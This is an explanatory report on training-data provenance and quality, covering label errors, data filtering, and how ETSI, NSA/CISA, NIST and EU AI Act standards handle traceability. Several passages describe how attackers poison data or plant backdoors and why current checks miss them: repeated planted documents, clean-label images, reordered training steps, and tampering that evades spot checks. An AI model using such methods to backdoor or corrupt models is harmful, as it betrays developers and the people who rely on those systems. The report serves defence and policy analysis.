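Even the test sets that researchers use to compare models contain many wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten popular test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used trained models to predict each item's label and flagged items where a model confidently disagreed with the dataset. Human reviewers checked flagged items and confirmed about half as errors. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten test sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

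These errors could change which model looked best. Scored against corrected labels, a small ImageNet model overtook a larger one if the share of originally mislabelled pictures rose by 6%. The larger models were apparently better at reproducing the labellers' habitual mistakes.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) rechecked questions from a multiple-choice test long used to compare language models. It estimated that 6.5% of the test's questions contained an error, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li et al., 2023) assessed training data by having a language model grade the 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers in Alpaca, a popular fine-tuning set. A model fine-tuned on the roughly 9,000 highest-graded pairs did better than one fine-tuned on all of them.

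Accidental labelling errors make deliberate ones harder to find. At an error rate of 3.3%, a set of a million labelled photographs contains 33,000 wrong labels. If an attacker adds 250 more, they make up less than 1% of the total errors. Correcting accidental errors therefore has some security value even if it doesn't catch the attack, because deliberate errors become a larger share of those that remain.

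### Which attacks the scores expose

Jung and colleagues tested their software on a table of 1,000 hospital records, a common benchmark for data cleaning. They corrupted it in six ways and compared the scores before and after. They were simulating accidents, but one of their errors, replacing a value with another from the same column, is almost exactly what an attacker does when flipping labels. These are the changes in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they corrupted half of the values in the affected columns:

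| Measure | Typing errors | Swapped values | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Syntactic accuracy | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.45 |
| Distribution of values | −0.37 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| Semantic accuracy | −0.48 | −0.57 | −0.52 |
| Semantic consistency | −0.51 | −0.89 | – |

Swapping half the values had almost no effect on syntactic accuracy because every swapped value was still valid. Semantic consistency detected swaps best, but it relies on columns that predict each other, as a postcode predicts a city. No other column in the table predicts a photograph's label. The semantic accuracy measure used a language model to judge each value against the rest of its record. For photographs, the equivalent would be a person or another model looking at the picture.

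One measure, the "risk of data inconsistency" score, moved in the wrong direction. It treats repeated values as a fault, so typing errors improved it by 0.38 by making values unique. That rule makes sense for serial numbers, but not for a column of sign types.

The experiment also corrupted far more data than a poisoning attack needs to. If the effect on semantic accuracy is proportional, swapping 0.1% of the values would lower the score by about 0.001, which is too small to notice when the standard deviation between Jung and colleagues' runs was 0.03. But the software can also list the individual values that failed, and that list is much more useful for security than the overall score. A hundred suspicious labels from one annotator would be worth investigating even if the overall score were excellent.

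Item-level checks can expose a fair number of crude attacks. A reviewer or a second model can spot a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Duplicate detection will find a document planted 250 times, and outlier detection will find sensor readings far outside the normal range. Quality filters for web text remove a lot of gibberish. An attacker can get around each of these checks with some effort, for example by rewording every copy of a planted document, but they take few resources to run and the developer has other reasons to run them.

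Northcutt and colleagues' method detects backdoors less reliably than random labeling mistakes. It flags labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability. If several hundred photographs with a yellow sticker carry the wrong label "speed limit", a model trained on some of them will probably predict that label for the others, so the method won't flag them. Using a model trained on separate clean data would be more reliable.

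Other attacks use no wrong labels. In *Poison Frogs!*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) altered images so slightly that people would still give them the same labels, yet a model trained on them misclassified a chosen target image. When they adapted a model that was already trained, a single altered image could be enough. If an attacker sent the road-sign company an image of a no-entry sign altered in this way, correctly labelled and with every field filled in, the image would pass all the checks above and raise coverage from 75% to 100%. Rare items are valuable to developers and attractive to attackers because the dataset has little else on the subject. The number lists that pass traits between models are also complete, valid and consistent.

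The word "integrity" is confusing here too. ETSI defines an integrity score as the average of completeness, accuracy and consistency, with accuracy measured as the share of values in a valid format or range. If an intruder changed every "stop" in the company's table to "give way", this score would not change, although a hash would reveal the alteration.

### Filtering as a safeguard

Unlike quality scores, which only describe a dataset, filtering changes it. Developers have long filtered web text to remove spam and duplicates, and recent experiments show that removing all text on a subject from the training data can limit what people can later make a model do.

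In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of such text, which was more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after pretraining. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit.

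Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar test on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering cut the model's margin above random guessing on harmful questions by a third, without significantly affecting its scores on general tests. Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and in the largest models it slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

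This is good evidence for filtering out a subject, but it doesn't apply to poisoning. A filter that removes 95% of the text on a dangerous subject leaves a model with much less to learn from, but one that removes 95% of poisoned documents can still leave enough to create a backdoor. Developers also know what text about nerve agents looks like, whereas a poisoned document can be about anything.

Filtering has drawbacks, especially when it is crude. Rathi and Radford found that removing whole documents reduced ability in neighbouring subjects more than removing only the relevant words and phrases, for the same loss of medical ability. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained without toxic text produced less of it but were worse at recognising it, which is a problem for a model meant to moderate a forum. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good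 Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, to the pretraining data of small models. Up to a point, this made it easier to steer the models away from toxic language afterwards, apparently because they had formed a clearer internal representation of it.

Filters can also make a dataset less representative. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a large collection of web text that excluded every page containing a word from a list of banned terms. This filter removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups, including harmless pages. After tightening a filter for security, a developer should therefore recalculate the coverage and distribution scores.

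## What AI security standards ask of developers

Many developers won't record where their data came from or measure its quality unless a customer, a regulator or a standard requires it. EN 304 223, the European Standard on baseline security for AI that ETSI published in December 2025, requires developers to do some of this work before they can claim conformity.

### From a British code to a European standard

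According to WiredGov, ETSI based the standard on the UK government's Code of Practice on AI cyber security and on guidelines for secure AI development from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. ETSI still refers to expectations in "the voluntary Code" when explaining why end-users form a separate group. The UK, in turn, planned to update its Code to match the standard.

ETSI first published the text in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. To become a European Standard, it also needed approval from national standards bodies, which considered it from 8 September to 8 December 2025. They then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

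This process did not change the substance of the provisions on data, but it changed the status of the references. ETSI's specification listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including frameworks from Google, Amazon and Cisco and a 2023 beta version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. The European Standard lists these documents only as helpful reading.

Conformity with ETSI's standard is voluntary. Its entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no related EU directive or regulation. CEN and CENELEC are drafting a separate standard, prEN 18282, to support the cybersecurity rules in the EU's AI Act.

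### The provisions on data

ETSI assigns duties to roles. Developers create or adapt a model, and system operators deploy and maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data, protect its integrity and set the policies for it. One organisation can hold several roles. The road-sign company is a developer, and its own data team or the delivery firm may be a custodian.

| Provision | Duty | Who bears it | Verb |
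|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-3 | Create an audit trail that covers the operation and life cycle of models, datasets and prompts | Developers | Shall |
| 5.2.1-1 | Keep a comprehensive inventory of assets and their dependencies | Developers, data custodians, system operators | Shall |
| 5.2.1-2 | Have processes and tools to track, authenticate, version and secure assets | Developers, data custodians, system operators | Shall |
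| 5.2.1-4.1 | Check and sanitise data, and repeat this when feedback or continuous learning changes the model | Developers, data custodians, system operators | Shall |
| 5.2.4-1 | Keep an audit trail of the system's design and maintenance plans | Developers | Shall |
| 5.2.4-1 | Make that documentation available to operators and custodians | Developers | Should |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | Include the sources of training data, with other security information | Developers | Should |
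| 5.2.4-1.2 | Release hashes of model components made available to others | Developers | Shall |
| 5.2.4-2 | Document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | Developers | Shall |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | Record at least the source, such as a page's address, and the date and time of retrieval | Developers | Should |

The audit trail in 5.1.2-3 is the broadest of these duties because it covers every dataset, whether the developer scraped it, bought it or made it. ETSI says the trail is for data preparation, security auditing and incident response, but doesn't specify what it has to contain or how long the developer has to keep it.

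The inventory could greatly improve traceability, since a list of dependencies should show which models were trained on which datasets. However, ETSI never defines "asset", so readers have to infer that the term includes datasets. The next provision requires companies to "authenticate" their assets, which is the closest the standard comes to requiring an integrity check on stored training data. A hash or a signature would be the obvious method, but a company could argue that passwords and a version number are enough, and the text doesn't clearly rule that out.

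The requirements for checks and sanitisation are equally open-ended. ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content, but specifies no test or threshold. A script that deletes duplicates and blurred photographs would arguably comply. The duty to repeat the checks is more valuable because it covers systems that keep learning in use, a concern Bezombes and colleagues had raised. A company that retrains every night on customers' photographs must also check those photographs every night.

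Two of ETSI's cross-references point to clauses that do not cover the topic they are cited for. ETSI requires companies to protect training data from unauthorised access and refers them to clause 5.2.3 "for details on securing data", but that clause deals with software, models and other components. The provision on sanitisation refers to clause 5.2.2 for rules on open source, but that clause contains no such rules.

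The standard requires developers and operators to analyse threats to their systems (*shall*), but only recommends that their threat modelling address attacks such as data poisoning (*should*).

### A developer that does the minimum

Suppose the road-sign company meets every requirement in the table and ignores every recommendation. Its inventory lists "web photographs, version 3" and the two models trained on them. A short document records that a crawler collected the photographs from driving blogs and photo-sharing sites between January and March. A script has removed the duplicates, and customers receive a hash of each finished model.

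A researcher then reports that one blog served doctored stop sign photographs for two weeks in February. With the inventory, the company can immediately name the two models at risk. But the company can't tell whether its crawler visited that blog, so it has to search the photographs or treat both models as suspect.

The company has the better argument that it conformed. ETSI put the page address and the retrieval time in a separate provision with "should", and that recommendation would have no purpose if the requirement to document where public data came from already included them. An assessor might still object, with some reason, that "photo-sharing sites" is too vague to meet the requirement, and that the company's audit trail is also supposed to support incident response and here it didn't.

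ETSI gives no reason for choosing the weaker verb. Perhaps it was thinking of developers who could not meet a strict rule because they rely on older or borrowed datasets with incomplete records. An exception for data collected before a certain date would have solved that problem. For new crawls, recording both fields takes little extra work, because crawling software such as Common Crawl's already stores them.

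The rule on hashes has a similar gap because it covers only model components. The delivery firm can send its footage to the company without a hash, although ETSI had warned in 2021 that each exchange of data can compromise its integrity.

Provision 5.2.4-2 covers only data from public sources. For purchased footage, contractors' labels and images from a generator, the standard recommends recording sources but requires only the general audit trail. It doesn't mention synthetic data. A company could therefore conform without recording which model generated its training examples. If that model turned out to pass on a hidden trait, this would be the most useful fact to have on record.

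Retiring a model also carries a risk. The developer has to involve the data custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". This protects confidential data, but records of the data may be needed if somebody discovers years later that it was poisoned, when other models built on the retired one are still in use. A sensible developer would delete the photographs and keep the addresses, times and hashes, which the word "applicable" seems to allow.

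### Borrowed models

A company that adapts someone else's model usually can't see the model's training data. ETSI allows for this by making each party's duty to check data proportional to its access. It requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Operators who choose a poorly documented model must also justify the choice in writing, carry out a risk assessment, apply mitigating controls and share the justification with end-users.

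ETSI (2025) gives an example in TR 104 128, its guide to implementing the specification. A company that sells fraud-detection software finds a model on a public hub that raises fewer false alarms than any rival. The model has no documentation, and its developer can't supply any. The company writes down why it wants the model, scans the file for malicious code, tests it against manipulated inputs and tries it on low-risk cases first. It also hires former members of the team that built the model to help with testing.

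This is a careful way to adopt an unknown model, and it satisfies the standard, but none of these steps would reliably reveal a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know. ETSI has probably accepted a practical compromise, because a ban on undocumented models would exclude many that companies already use. As a result, a system can conform even if nobody can trace most of its training data.

### The examples in the guide

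The guide uses four imaginary organisations as examples: a company with a chatbot app, a seller of fraud-detection software, a large provider of language models and a small group that releases an open model. For each provision, ETSI describes what each organisation might do. Like ETSI's other reports, the guide sets no requirements.

The guide is often specific where the standard is vague. For the inventory, ETSI suggests a register that lists each model's version, its source, the datasets used to train it and any retraining. Including datasets in the register means that they count as assets, at least informally. For the audit trail, the guide suggests logging changes to datasets automatically. Critical systems can keep these logs on write-once storage, where entries can't be changed.

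The guide advises the language-model provider to record which scraper it used for public data, when it retrieved the data, and any poisoning risks it noticed. The small group has volunteers who contribute data, so it requires each of them to enter the address and time in a form, which creates the record before the data is accepted. The fraud-detection company adds contact details and a link to documentation for each commercial dataset, which partly makes up for the standard's focus on public sources.

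ETSI also recommends checksums (short values, such as hashes, that change when a file changes) for datasets. It notes that ordinary software bills of materials don't cover models or datasets, and that versions for machine learning are still emerging. Until those versions mature, it advises companies to rely on checksums and the software that manages their training runs.

The examples of sanitisation are weaker. The language-model provider runs scripts that look for bias, offensive language and duplicates. These would miss most of the poisoned documents described earlier, especially those written as ordinary prose. In the guide's example of an incident, the company examines its recent training data after a 20% jump in fraud signals, finds skewed entries and goes back to an earlier model. This approach works for an attack that visibly changes the results, but a backdoor that hasn't been triggered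 would not cause such a jump.

### What the 2021 report recommended

The standard could have required more, because ETSI had already worked out in some detail what a complete record would contain. ETSI's *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) found no existing framework for the subject and argued that tailored standards were worthwhile, even though ordinary security practice would stop many of the threats.

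To protect the whole chain, ETSI proposed applying hashes and signatures to at least the following:

- the raw data, as it arrived from sensors or other sources
- exact information on how the developer cleaned, transformed and augmented it
- the model's architecture, the training settings, the random seeds and the parameters at the start and end
- the output of training and testing

The random seeds determine, among other things, the order in which a model sees its training examples. ETSI cites research in which an attacker degraded a model just by changing that order. Checking hashes would not reveal such an attack, because every example is genuine and every file matches its hash. Another engineer who has the seeds can reproduce the intended order and notice the difference.

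Checking the complete chain essentially means training the model again, which is very expensive. A developer can save money by storing the parameters at intermediate points and rerunning only some of the steps between them, but ETSI warns that a strong attacker would probably get past such spot checks. For example, if an attacker tampered with one of 10,000 training steps, a checker who reran 100 steps at random would have a 1% chance of finding the tampering. If the attacker tampered with 100 steps, the checker would still miss all of them more than a third of the time. ETSI therefore suggests full verification for high-risk applications.

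Its recommendations for future standards were much more modest than this list. It advised against naming particular technologies in a standard, since they change quickly and require expertise, and instead proposed five principles: hash checks, retraining on trusted data where possible, ordinary security practice such as restricting access, logging at every stage, and ordinary supply-chain security. Logging and supply-chain security became requirements in EN 304 223, but hash checks on data, the easiest of the five to specify, did not.

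ETSI has since reissued the report as TR 104 048. ETSI describes the report's scope in almost the same words as in 2021, and the scope still includes an analysis of gaps that a standard might fill.

### Securing the computers

A dataset can also change while it sits in a data centre. In June 2026 ETSI announced TS 104 033, *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), for the computing platforms on which companies train and run models (ETSI, 2026). It is a full technical specification, so its provisions can bind anyone who claims to conform to it. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that it covers platform components, interfaces and services, and is meant to protect models, datasets, training processes and the running of finished models.

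This matters most for the road-sign company's cloud provider, which EN 304 223 covers only indirectly. Under that standard, developers and operators *should* make sure their cloud contracts support compliance. A specification for the platform gives them concrete requirements to write into those contracts.

The new specification strengthens data integrity but does not help much with provenance, because a secure platform does not protect against photographs that somebody doctored before the company collected them.

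### The American and allied guidance

*AI Data Security* (NSA, CISA and partners, 2025) gives the most thorough technical advice on protecting datasets. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in sensitive work, such as defence contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The advice is voluntary, but it goes well beyond EN 304 223 on signatures and lineage.

Under this guidance, the delivery firm would sign its footage before sending it, and whoever later changes the data would sign the new version. The agencies recommend signatures that a future quantum computer shouldn't be able to forge. The company would keep everything in a signed database where people can add entries but can't alter old ones. An engineer who crops or mirrors a photograph and keeps the result would add it as a new entry with a note of the change.

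The agencies specify that the company verify the database's certificate at the start of each training run. If the check fails, the company is to stop the run and audit the whole database for changes. EN 304 223 contains nothing this specific.

The agencies also recommend secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a computer where other programs can't read or alter the data being processed. Together these measures make it hard for an intruder or a single employee to change stored data unnoticed. The signature on each change also identifies who made it, which provides a good record of lineage.

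Permanent storage can conflict with the need to delete data. The agencies accept that a company may need to remove old material, and ETSI's 2021 report notes that privacy laws can give people a right to have their data erased. To meet both needs, a company could delete a photograph and keep its hash and history, but it could then no longer show anyone what the photograph contained.

For lists of web addresses such as COYO-700M, the agencies adopt Carlini and colleagues' proposal to publish a hash for each item. They add that curators should periodically download the items again and review any that have changed.

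Most of these measures don't work for crawls of the open web, as the agencies openly acknowledge. They can offer little beyond Carlini and colleagues' suggestion to trust an item only when it appears on many websites. An organisation that lacks the resources to vet the data properly should not use web crawls until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists.

Few developers of large language models could follow that advice, since most of their text comes from web crawls. Testing whether a claim appears on many websites is also unreliable, because the automated commenting that Graf and colleagues considered could put identical text on thousands of sites, which would look like broad agreement. The same test would reject true facts that only one specialist site has published.

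Some of the advice on poisoning is outdated. The agencies suggest that when there are few poisoned examples, developers can add clean data to "outnumber" them so that the model forgets them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues give developers reason not to rely on this against a backdoor, although more data may still dilute ordinary errors.

The agencies' rule of thumb for telling an attack from normal change is also doubtful. They suggest that slow changes in a model's performance probably reflect drift, meaning that the world no longer matches the training data, while abrupt changes more likely reflect an attack. But a backdoor may cause no change until someone triggers it, and ETSI's 2021 report mentions attackers who shift a data filter's boundary over a long period, which would look like drift.

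Finally, the agencies advise buyers to consider demanding formal certification that a supplier's systems are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier who has never looked for compromised data could truthfully certify this. The agencies also say that suppliers should ideally provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results, which would be considerably more useful than the certificate.

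### NIST and ISO/IEC

SP 800-218A (2024) adapts NIST's general framework for secure software development to generative AI. It recommends checking data for signs of poisoning, bias and tampering before training, tracking the data's provenance where it is known, and documenting which data has no known provenance. EN 304 223 lacks the last recommendation, which would be easy to add. This documentation distinguishes data that nobody can trace from data whose provenance somebody forgot to record.

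SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that NIST maintains for US federal systems, includes a provenance control that can cover data. Each organisation decides which systems, components and data the control applies to, so it covers a training set only if the organisation includes it. In 2025 NIST began adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, which are sets of controls tailored to a particular kind of system.

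ISO/IEC 27090, which was still being drafted in 2025, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, including poisoning. It complements the management standard ISO/IEC 27001. Because it is guidance, assessors couldn't certify a developer against it even once it is final, but it may still influence what they regard as normal practice.

### How much of the gap remains

Bezombes and colleagues judged that the traceability of data and AI components was largely unaddressed in 2023. Many documents have since covered the subject, but few combine binding wording with useful detail.

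| Document | Main contribution to traceability | Can someone claim conformity? | Largest remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Compulsory audit trail and inventory | Yes | No compulsory fields and no hashes for datasets |
| TR 104 048 and its 2021 predecessor | Case for hashing data and logging every stage | No | No requirements |
| TS 104 033 | Protection of data on the computing platform | Yes, for a platform | Data that was already harmful on arrival |
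| NSA and CISA guidance | Signed history of every stored change | No | Web crawls |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Record of data with unknown provenance | No | Detail left to the developer |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on threats, including poisoning | No | No requirements |

EN 304 223 makes the biggest difference because it is the only one of these documents that requires developers who claim conformity to keep a record of their datasets. It seems to close the gap only partly, because two conforming developers can keep records of very different value.

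ETSI could supply most of what is missing by rewording its existing provisions. If it turned the recommendation on source and retrieval time into a requirement and extended the rule on hashes to datasets, the road-sign company could answer the researcher's question about the blog in minutes. Neither change would identify a doctored photograph that nobody has reported.

Customers can set stricter requirements by contract without waiting for a new edition of the standard. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) advises organisations to put cyber security requirements into their contracts with suppliers. A buyer of the road-sign model could copy provision 5.2.4-2.1 into the contract, replace "should" with "shall", and also ask for a hash of each dataset.

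## What EU law and its supporting standards require

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes some of this record-keeping a legal duty. Its strictest rules for systems on the market apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers products that other EU laws already regulate, such as lifts and medical devices, when AI is a safety component or the product itself. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and road traffic management. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name.

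Most of these rules do not apply directly to the road-sign company's in-car model, because vehicles are in a part of Annex I for which the Act leaves the requirements to product-specific laws. Those laws will include matching requirements "in due course", according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

But suppose the company also sells a version to a motorway operator. This version uses roadside cameras to monitor the electronic speed and lane-closure signs, and it closes a lane when a sign is wrong. It is a safety component in the management of road traffic, so it is high-risk under Annex III and the full duties apply.

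### Three duties for one dataset

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the quality and handling of data. Davenport (2025) discusses it for the writers of its supporting standards in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The provider needs data governance practices that cover where the data came from and how it was collected, labelled, cleaned and merged. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place where the system will be used, so photographs taken only in Lisbon may not be suitable for a system used on a Finnish motorway. The same rules apply to validation and testing data.

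Article 10 does not mention poisoning. It covers crude attacks indirectly, because a deliberately wrong label is still an error. It offers much less protection against an image with a correct label and a few altered pixels, or against lists of numbers that pass a hidden trait to a model trained on them.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks that providers must guard against. Paragraph 5 of the article requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. The Act does not specify which techniques to use.

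Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the provider must put in the system's technical documentation before selling the system. Where relevant, this includes datasheets describing the training data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the data was obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned. The documentation must also describe the cybersecurity measures.

All three duties apply to the motorway version's data:

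| Part of the data | Article 10 | Article 15 | Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from public websites | Do they cover the operator's signs and weather, and where did they originate? | Could someone have planted doctored pictures? | Which sites they came from and how the company chose them |
| The contractor's labels | Are they right? | Could an annotator have sabotaged them? | How the labelling worked |
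| The model that the company started from | Hard to answer, because the company never saw its training data | Could it contain a backdoor? | Whose model it was and how the company changed it |

Annex IV covers the origin of purchased footage and contractors' labels as well as public data, whereas EN 304 223's specific rule on documenting origin covers only public data. Providers must keep their documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, according to a mapping of the Act to ETSI documents (ETSI, 2025).

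But the Act doesn't specify how detailed a description of provenance has to be. It doesn't require retrieval times or hashes, so a description like "driving blogs, January to March" might be enough. The Act also lets small and medium-sized companies supply the Annex IV information in simplified form, and the 2026 amendments extended this to some slightly larger ones. How much these companies have to report about provenance will depend on the form the Commission draws up for them.

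### Getting records from suppliers

Much of the information that Annex IV requires belongs to other companies. The Act therefore requires providers and their suppliers of models, tools, services, components or processes to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the providers need. The amendments added fines for breaking this rule.

An annotation contractor supplies a service, so the road-sign company has good grounds to demand a record of who labelled which photograph. Its position with the delivery firm is less certain, because the rule doesn't mention datasets and the firm could argue that dashcam footage is not a component of the finished system. Anyone who publishes components under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model, so a company that trains on an open dataset cannot oblige anyone to answer questions about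 it.

The Act also requires providers to delete some data. A recruitment firm may use sensitive personal data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to look for bias if no other data will do. It must delete that data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The firm keeps a record of why it needed the data, but an investigator can't repeat the bias check after the data has been deleted.

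### How a harmonised standard works

Phrases such as "sufficiently representative" and "where appropriate" give a provider little idea of how much is enough. Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the detail. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe how one comes about:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that names the legal provisions in need of support.
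2. A working group of their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text, with an annex that links its requirements to those provisions.
3. Independent consultants, whom the Commission appoints, check the links.
4. National standards bodies collect comments on the draft, a stage called the enquiry, and later vote on the final version.
5. The EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

A provider that follows the standard can claim a presumption of conformity only from the fifth step on. This means that authorities assume the provider has met the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show that it hasn't. A provider can instead defend its own method, but Bisconti and Galisai expect that to be laborious, because an assessor would have to judge unfamiliar evidence case by case.

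The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that the annex in the second step links to the standard. If the annex links the dataset standard to Article 10 but not to Article 15, a provider that follows the standard gets no presumption about poisoning.

According to ETSI's mapping, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write these standards, and ETSI's documents can at most serve as references. One of those documents, TS 104 224 on transparency, already requires a system's documentation to state where each data source comes from and how its authenticity was verified.

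### The two drafts on data

Two drafts matter most for training data. (The prefix "prEN" marks a European Standard that is still a draft.)

prEN 18284 covers the quality and governance of datasets. Its scope, which StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* reproduces, includes design choices, data collection and preparation, and ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. It doesn't mention security. Davenport, the convenor (chair) of the working group responsible, outlined the draft as it stood in June 2025. It had separate parts on raw data and on annotations, followed by parts on releasing a dataset, maintaining and retiring it, and keeping test data independent.

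prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity and comes from a different working group of the same committee. CEN-CENELEC gives data poisoning its own clause, with a heading for each of the five verbs in Article 15, and treats model poisoning in the same way. Later clauses deal with tests of resistance to poisoning, the events in a system's life that call for new tests, and documentation. A binding annex lists AI-specific assets, so a provider may at last find out whether a dataset counts as one, which EN 304 223 leaves readers to infer.

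The cybersecurity draft explicitly does not guarantee protection against every attack. A provider that can't reasonably use a given technique may substitute another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while methods for finding backdoors are immature, but it means that two conforming providers could have quite different defences.

The draft is also supposed to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is good enough. Bisconti and Galisai doubt that a general standard can set performance thresholds that suit every sector, since an error rate that is acceptable in content moderation could be dangerous in medicine. They would leave the thresholds to separate standards for each sector. Until those exist, the motorway operator's supplier will probably have to choose and justify its own pass mark for a poisoning test.

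### Poisoned data as a cross-reference

In Davenport's outline, the dataset draft has a section on poisoned data (7.10) and another on poisoned annotations (8.11). He notes only a cross-reference to cybersecurity beside each. For bias, he likewise notes only cross-references to a separate draft.

This makes sense because people who know how to measure representativeness don't necessarily know how attackers work, and because two sets of rules on poisoning could contradict each other. A cross-reference is the kind of formal link that Bezombes and colleagues recommended in their review for ENISA to prevent such conflicts. Both drafts now belong to JTC 21, so the two subjects are also more closely linked than they were in 2023. StandICT.eu lists Patrick Bezombes, the review's first-named author, as a convenor involved with the dataset draft.

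Still, the division of work between the two groups could leave gaps. Suppose an annotator deliberately labels 300 pictures of a closed lane as "open". To find that annotator's other labels, the motorway company needs a record of who labelled each picture. The dataset group might not require this record because sabotage is a matter for the cybersecurity group. The cybersecurity group might not require it either, because record-keeping about labels is data governance, which its draft explicitly does not replace. The company could then conform to both standards and still be unable to find the annotator's other labels.

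The link is also one-way, because CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft has no normative references, the documents a reader must apply in order to conform. An informative annex discusses how the draft interacts with other standards, but a provider can conform to the draft without applying the dataset standard. However, the draft's clauses on resolving an attack will be hard to carry out without good lineage records.

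A third subject falls outside both drafts. The cybersecurity draft excludes conventional security for the computers and networks on which an AI system depends. If an intruder breaks into the company's storage and swaps some photographs, the draft covers the swap, which is data poisoning, but not the security of the storage itself. Other standards cover storage security, but here too somebody has to check that those standards and the draft fit together.

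It is also not entirely clear who counts as an attacker. Article 15 and the draft's introduction both refer to "unauthorised third parties", but an annotator has permission to edit labels and so may not fit that description. A provider would still be unwise to assume that sabotage by a contractor is excluded, because the draft's definition of data poisoning covers any attacker who manipulates training data. Clearer wording would remove the doubt.

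The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that one of the committee's task groups expects inconsistencies, gaps and overlaps between the working groups. The task group planned to work through specific examples to see how requirements pass from one draft to another. Poisoned annotations would be a good example. The cross-references in Davenport's outline predate a major rewrite of the cybersecurity draft, so someone will need to check that the new text still covers what the dataset group left to it.

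### Where the drafts stand

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026). ETUC reports that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

The cybersecurity draft is the more advanced of the two. The Commission reviewed it in late 2025 and found that it needed a series of improvements before it could become a harmonised standard, so the drafting team rewrote it. The new version went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026. CEN-CENELEC has scheduled publication for 12 January 2027, which looks optimistic because the draft reached the enquiry stage more than eight months after the August 2025 date in the same schedule.

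The dataset draft seems to be well behind, although work on it began in September 2024. In December 2025 its working group was still asking for contributions and hoped to have a working draft by early 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, shows both drafts under development in July 2026, and the parliamentary briefing gave the same status in October.

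EN 18286 is the only standard requested by the Commission that has been published so far. It describes the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. The Luxembourg list shows it as published by July, whereas the briefing dates the harmonised standard to October, possibly because it counts from a later formal step. A quality management system includes procedures for acquiring, labelling and storing data, so EN 18286 should help with traceability. But like ISO 9001, it applies to the organisation, so a provider can run its procedures well and still have a poor dataset.

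### When the duties apply

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, giving the late standards as one reason. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

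The Commission originally proposed that the rules start only once the necessary standards and other support were available, but the adopted text has fixed dates. If the dataset standard is late again, the motorway version will still have to comply with Article 10 from December 2027, and the company will have to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" means.

A company that puts the first unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028. The amended text doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as a design change. Whether Article 10 applies to a system that retrains every night could depend on this. Systems intended for public authorities have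 to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

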